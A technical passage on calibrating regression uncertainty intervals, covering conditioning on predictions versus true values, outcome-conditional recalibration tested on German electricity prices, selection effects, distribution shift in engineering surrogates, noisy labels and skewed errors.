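We shouldn't use a scaling factor to correct this. The user knows the prediction but not the true value, and among cases with a prediction of 1.25, only 4% have a true value above 2.5. The interval for that prediction, 0.09 to 2.41, is right for the group as a whole. To cover 90% of cases with a true value of 2.5, we would have to make every interval 63% wider, because we can't tell which cases those are. Overall coverage would then rise to 99%.

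Another option is to use the measurement itself as the prediction, with the interval X ± 1.64. This interval has 90% coverage for every true value, but no longer for every measurement.

| Interval | Overall coverage | Coverage when the true value is 2.5 | Coverage when the measurement is 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X/2 ± 1.16 | 90% | 43% | 90% |
| X ± 1.64 | 90% | 90% | 71% |

The second interval is 41% wider and does worse for the people who have to act on a high measurement. Giving the model more information is a better remedy. If the model is given the average of two independent measurements, the ideal intervals get narrower and cover 60% of the cases at 2.5 instead of 43%.

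Judging forecasts by their performance on extreme outcomes can therefore reward bad forecasts. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch et al., 2015) simulates a similar problem with somewhat noisier predictions. The ideal forecast had a mean absolute error of 0.64, while an "extremist" forecast that added 2.5 to every prediction had an error of 2.51. On the highest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist forecast did better, with an error of 1.16 compared with 1.35 for the ideal forecast.

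When predictions are plotted against true values, this effect typically appears as predictions that are too low at the top and too high at the bottom. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) advises grouping cases by prediction instead and comparing each group's average outcome with the prediction. A real fault at high predictions will still show up in this comparison, and hyperfine factors can correct it. Lerch and colleagues recommend weighted versions of proper scores for comparing forecasts with an emphasis on extremes. The CRPS, for example, adds up squared errors over all thresholds, and a weighted version can give more weight to the dangerous thresholds while still using every case.

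### Calibration within a range of outcomes

There is a fair way to ask whether a forecast describes extreme outcomes well. Wessel and Allen (2026), in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, restrict the forecast to the same range as the outcomes. For a range from a to b, they keep only the part of the predicted distribution F that lies in the range and rescale it to a total probability of 1:

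$$F^{[a,b)}(x)=\frac{F(x)-F(a)}{F(b)-F(a)}.$$

A forecast is outcome-conditionally calibrated on the range if it meets two conditions:

$$P\big(F^{[a,b)}(Y)\le u\mid a\le Y<b\big)=u\ \text{ for every } u,\qquad P(a\le Y<b)=E[F(b)-F(a)].$$

The first condition is that PIT values from the restricted forecast are uniform among outcomes in the range. The second is that outcomes fall in the range as often as the forecasts predict on average.

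Auto-calibration implies both conditions, so the ideal model above meets them for every range. It is outcome-conditionally calibrated for values above 2, even though its 90% intervals contain just under half of the true values in that range. Outcome-conditional calibration therefore doesn't guarantee 90% coverage among rare outcomes. It also doesn't require a forecast to distinguish the cases where they are more likely, since a forecast that always gives the long-run distribution of outcomes meets both conditions too.

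The recalibration method has four steps:

1. Divide the possible outcomes into ranges, such as negative and non-negative prices.
2. For each range, take the calibration cases whose true value fell in it, compute their restricted PIT values, and fit a quantile map T as in global quantile recalibration.
3. Find one constant c for each range such that, after multiplying every forecast's probabilities by these constants and rescaling them to add up to 1, the average probability of each range matches its observed frequency.
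4. For a new case, adjust the probability of each range with the constants and reshape the distribution within each range with its map.

The last step doesn't need the new case's true value, because it corrects all the ranges at once. For example, a forecast might give a 4% chance of a negative electricity price and a 2% chance of a price below −20 euros. If c is 1.5 for negative prices and 1 for the rest, the chance of a negative price becomes (1.5 × 0.04) / (1.5 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.96), or 5.9%. Half of the forecast's original probability for negative prices lies below −20, so that price has a restricted PIT value of 0.5. If only 30% of the restricted PIT values were below 0.5, the new chance of a price below −20 is 30% of 5.9%, or 1.8%.

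Wessel and Allen tested the method on hourly electricity prices in Germany, which turn negative when generation exceeds demand. Prices were negative in 1.9% of hours from 2015 to 2020. They refitted each correction weekly on the previous 182 days of forecasts and evaluated the results over 2019 and 2020. The calibration error in the table is Kuleshov and colleagues' sum of squared gaps, taken over ten quantile levels.

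| Correction | Error over all hours | Error within negative prices | CRPS (euros per MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0009 | 0.061 | 2.65 |
| Global quantile recalibration | 0.0008 | 0.064 | 2.67 |
| Kuleshov and Deshpande's method | 0.0006 | 0.129 | 2.78 |
| Outcome-conditional recalibration | 0.0004 | 0.005 | 2.70 |

All four versions look well calibrated over all hours, with typical gaps of about 1 percentage point or less. In hours with negative prices, outcome-conditional recalibration reduced the typical gap from about 8 points to about 2. Much of the remaining gap is due to chance. If 3% of the test hours had negative prices, even a calibrated forecast would have an error of about 0.003.

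The original network predicted negative prices about as often as they occurred, but the prices it predicted were too far below zero because its family of distributions didn't fit them well. Global recalibration could hardly correct this, since negative prices make up so little of the data. Kuleshov and Deshpande's method is designed to achieve auto-calibration, which would have solved the problem in theory, but in practice the method doubled the error. Outcome-conditional recalibration raised the CRPS by about 2%, a small increase that seems acceptable if negative prices matter to the user.

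Wessel and Allen also tested ten standard datasets, dividing the outcomes of each into five ranges. For a dropout network on protein data, the average error within the ranges was 0.43 before correction, 0.37 after global recalibration and 0.0007 after their method. Their method tended to give slightly worse overall calibration than global recalibration, but applying a global map afterwards usually fixed that. It also needs enough calibration cases in each range, and in the electricity study a 182-day window held only about 80 to 150 negative prices.

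### Acting on only some of the predictions

The interval X ± 1.64 from the measurement example has 90% coverage overall. Suppose a laboratory follows up only the highest 1% of measurements, those above 3.29. For a measurement of exactly 3.29, the interval starts at 1.645, and half of the true values are below that, so coverage is 50%. It falls further for higher measurements. Measurements are in the top 1% partly because their noise was positive, so the true values tend to be lower than the measurements. The ideal model accounts for this, and its intervals keep their 90% coverage however the laboratory selects measurements.

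Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, give the general rule that if cases are independent and selection depends only on the inputs of the new cases, coverage that is correct for every input is also correct for the selected cases. However, no useful method can guarantee coverage for every input, and correct average coverage does not guarantee correct coverage for the selected cases.

Selecting the most confident predictions causes a related problem. Suppose every error has a standard deviation of 1, but the model predicts 0.7 for a random half of cases and 1.3 for the rest. Conformal calibration multiplies these predictions by 1.89 to get 90% coverage overall. A user who trusts only the narrower intervals gets 81% coverage, because those intervals are narrow only by mistake. In practice, some differences in width reflect real differences in uncertainty, but the narrowest intervals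 still tend to include the cases where the model underestimates uncertainty most.

Selection can greatly raise the error rate among the selected cases when few qualify. Jin and Ren cite an earlier analysis of drug data in which prediction sets had a nominal error rate of 1%, but more than 30% of the "active" labels were wrong. The average guarantee can still hold in such a case. If only 3% of compounds are labelled active and a third of those labels are wrong, the errors make up just 1% of all compounds.

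Jin and Ren found the same pattern in regression. When they predicted how strongly drugs bind to their targets, ordinary conformal intervals covered too few of the drug-target pairs with the highest predictions and too many of those with the lowest. When they predicted how long patients would stay in intensive care, coverage could be too low among patients whose intervals were less than five days wide, and among those whose 90% intervals ended before day six. A hospital that planned its beds around these apparently safe predictions would be wrong more often than it expected.

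We can correct for this by calibrating on cases that would have passed the same selection. If the rule is a fixed cutoff, such as a prediction above 5, we can restrict calibration to cases with predictions above 5, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* also explains. A rule such as "the 20 highest predictions in this batch" is harder, because each case's selection depends on the other cases in the batch. Jin and Ren's method swaps the new case with each calibration case in turn, checks whether the rule would have selected the calibration case in its place, and sets the interval from the scores of those that qualify. This gives the nominal coverage among selected cases, but the intervals are often longer, and the method needs enough qualifying calibration cases.

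Widening every interval is a less reliable solution. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) simulates the related problem of picking the largest of several estimates and computing an interval for its true value. Intervals widened by a Bonferroni correction covered the true value more than 90% of the time overall, but less than 90% of the time when the selected candidate did not have the largest true value.

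### New conditions

A correction fitted under one set of conditions may not hold under another. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, tested this on networks that replace slow engineering simulations. They trained the networks to predict air pressure and friction on the surfaces of fastback cars, whose roofs slope down to the tail. They then fitted a single scaling factor for each output on 100 other fastbacks and applied the factors to new fastbacks, to notchbacks, which have a separate boot, and to estates, which have a long roof and a blunt rear.

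The three methods were a Gaussian-process output layer, dropout and an ensemble of five networks. The table gives the coverage of their 95% intervals after scaling.

| Test cars | Gaussian process | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastbacks | 94.9% | 94.8% | 95.4% |
| Notchbacks | 92.7% | 93.3% | 94.7% |
| Estates | 91.1% | 92.9% | 94.7% |

Coverage was nearly perfect on new fastbacks, and the ensemble's factors also worked well on the other shapes. For the Gaussian process, the root-mean-square z-score rose from 1.00 on fastbacks to 1.34 on estates, so typical errors on estates were about a third larger than the predicted uncertainty.

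Changing the direction of the airflow worsened calibration much more. Tangsali and colleagues trained other networks on the flow around wing sections at angles from about −2.5 to 12.5 degrees, then tested them up to 2.5 degrees beyond either end. With factors fitted inside the range, the root-mean-square z-score outside it was 4.66 for the Gaussian process and 2.05 for dropout. If the errors were Gaussian, nominal 95% intervals would then cover about 33% and 66% of true values. Dropout's lower score isn't a clear advantage, because its predictions were already inaccurate inside the range and became only slightly worse outside it.

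The intervals fail because the errors grow faster than the stated uncertainty. For surface pressure on estates, the Gaussian process had 24% larger errors than on fastbacks but only 4% larger standard deviations. A single scaling factor can't correct the intervals for both body types. Users also may not be able to detect the problem from the stated uncertainty. On average, notchbacks received almost the same uncertainty as fastbacks, so using it to distinguish the two did not work much better than chance.

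Calibrated intervals can also mislead without an obvious change in conditions. In simulated car crashes, the Gaussian process's scaled 95% intervals covered 93% of displacements at the measuring points. All seven test designs were within the range of the training data, but the errors in two of the crashes were 3.5 times as large as in the others, although the stated uncertainties were the same. The average coverage didn't reveal this difference, though seven crashes are too few to estimate how often it occurs.

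In *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) adjusted the 90% intervals of five common methods to cover exactly 90% of the validation data. Without a shift, coverage on test data stayed close to 90%. When they trained networks to count cells in images with 50 to 150 cells and tested them on images with 1 to 200, coverage fell to about 59%, even for an ensemble of Gaussian networks. If the test counts were evenly spread and coverage inside the training range stayed at 90%, coverage outside it was about 27%.

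On tissue images from a different hospital, intervals from most methods covered 55% to 70% of the true values, and no method reached 90% coverage on any of the six real datasets. Conformal prediction failed too, because its guarantee requires the calibration and test cases to be exchangeable, and under these shifts they were not. Gustafsson and colleagues also tested networks that withheld predictions for images that looked unlike the training images. These did better than the other methods, but many of the remaining intervals were still overconfident.

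Only labelled cases collected under the new conditions give direct evidence of how the model performs there. A hospital that changes its ECG machines can compare the model's intervals with results for the first few hundred patients before relying on it again. If coverage is too low but errors still rise and fall with the stated uncertainty, a new scaling factor may be enough. If errors no longer follow the stated uncertainty, the network probably needs retraining. When engineers can foresee a change, they can hold out a whole body style or hospital during development and measure how far coverage falls.

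### Noisy reference labels

Calibration treats the labels as the truth, but many labels are measurements or human judgments with errors of their own. Suppose the model's errors have standard deviation τ and the labels have independent noise with standard deviation ν. The observed errors then have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\tau^2+\nu^2},$$

and calibration widens the intervals to match. If ν equals τ, nominal 90% intervals contain 90% of the noisy labels but 98% of the true values. A test set with the same noise will show 90% coverage and hide the excess width.

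Cohen, Goldberger and Tirer (2025), in *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models Under Label Noise*, measured this for networks that estimate a person's age from a chest X-ray. They added noise to the calibration labels with a standard deviation one fifth of that of the ages themselves. Nominal 90% intervals then covered 96% of the true ages. Their average length was 0.95 standard deviations of age, against 0.58 with clean labels. (The conformal multipliers, 3.73 and 2.48, imply that the intervals should be about 50% longer, not 64%, so the printed lengths may be slightly off.)

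Their correction removes the noise from the distribution of labels to estimate how often an interval would contain the clean label, then reduces the multiplier until estimated coverage falls to 90%. On the X-rays, coverage fell to 90.6% and the average interval length to 0.67. The method requires the noise level, but moderate errors in it did little harm. When Cohen and colleagues assumed a level a quarter too low or too high, coverage was 91.5% or 88.5%, respectively.

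When a network has learned from noisy labels, its stated variance includes the label noise. For the easiest cases, that variance should be almost entirely label noise, so averaging the lowest 1% of stated variances gives an estimate of the noise. This method gave noise levels of 0.205 and 0.314 when the true levels were 0.2 and 0.3. It fails if even the easiest cases are hard to predict.

The wider interval is right for predicting the next noisy reading but too wide for estimating the true value.

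*Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) finds that noisy labels usually make coverage of the true values too high, and concludes that users should generally feel safe except in a few adversarial cases. But some ordinary label errors make coverage too low. Suppose the training and calibration labels both come from a faulty instrument that reads too high by one standard deviation of the model's error. The network learns the bias, so its 90% intervals contain 90% of the readings but only 74% of the true values.

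The intervals can also become too narrow if experts see the model's prediction before they label. If this moves every label halfway towards the prediction, the observed errors are half their true size, and nominal 90% intervals contain 59% of true values. For classification, *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) shows that label noise can push coverage in either direction. Relabelling a small part of the test set with independent experts or a better instrument is therefore worthwhile.

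### Too wide to settle the question

An interval can have perfect coverage and still be too wide to settle a user's decision. Suppose a user in the measurement example needs to know whether the true value is above 1. The ideal 90% interval lies entirely on one side of 1 in only 41% of cases, nearly always below it.

In the simulated crashes, for example, after scaling, the 95% intervals for displacement covered 93% of the true values with the Gaussian process and 98% with dropout. But at each model's average predicted standard deviation, the intervals would be 194 mm and 125 mm wide. An engineer who must keep a part from moving more than 100 mm into the cabin would often learn little from either.

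Reporting the average width alongside coverage helps, but the share of intervals that lie entirely on one side of the user's cutoff is more informative. If that share is low, recalibration can't raise it without lowering coverage. The user then needs a more accurate model, better inputs, or a full simulation of the cases whose intervals contain the cutoff.

### A symmetric interval around a skewed error

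Many quantities have a long tail on one side. Suppose patients with the same prediction stay in intensive care for four days on average, and their stays follow an exponential distribution, in which short stays are common and a few are very long. A symmetric interval around the mean needs a half-width of 5.2 days to cover 90% of stays, so it runs from −1.2 to 9.2 days. Its coverage is correct, but all the stays it misses are longer than 9.2 days.

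A manager who assumes that 5% of stays fall beyond each end of the interval will expect 5% of patients to stay longer than 9.2 days, but 10% do. The interval with 5% of stays on each side runs from 0.2 to 12.0 days. Its upper end is nearly three days higher, which matters for planning beds.

Impossible values such as −1.2 days are an obvious sign of the problem, but it often occurs without them. Counting the misses above and below the interval separately will reveal it. A network can learn the skew by predicting quantiles or the logarithm of the stay, and conformalized quantile regression can calibrate each end of the interval separately.

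### One person, or many intervals at once

Average coverage of 90% doesn't justify a doctor telling a patient that there is a 90% chance their true value lies in the interval, because coverage can differ widely between cases, as in the two-group example. Resin and colleagues warn against relying on techniques that make forecasts look calibrated by one definition but leave them far from auto-calibrated. They recommend combining checks based on different definitions.

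It is more accurate to say that about 90% of the intervals this model gives for patients like those in its test set contain the true value. If the doctor has relevant information that the model wasn't given, such as that the patient was moving during the recording, coverage among similar recordings is a better guide. If nobody has measured that coverage, the doctor can't put a number on the chance that this patient's interval contains the true value.

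The chance that at least one interval misses its true value also grows with the number of intervals. If ten 90% intervals are independent, the chance that all ten contain their true values is about 35%. If each interval really has 99% coverage, that chance is at least 90%, even if the errors are related.

The uncertainty of a total also depends on how the individual errors are correlated. If 100 predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the error of their sum has a standard deviation of 10. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, that standard deviation is 71. Tangsali and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of a car's drag, which adds up forces over its whole surface, in two ways. They first treated the errors at different points as independent, then calculated the drag separately from each ensemble member's complete prediction and used the spread of the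 results. The two standard deviations differed by a factor of 15 to 22. An interval for a total therefore needs its own calibration, with observed totals as the labels.
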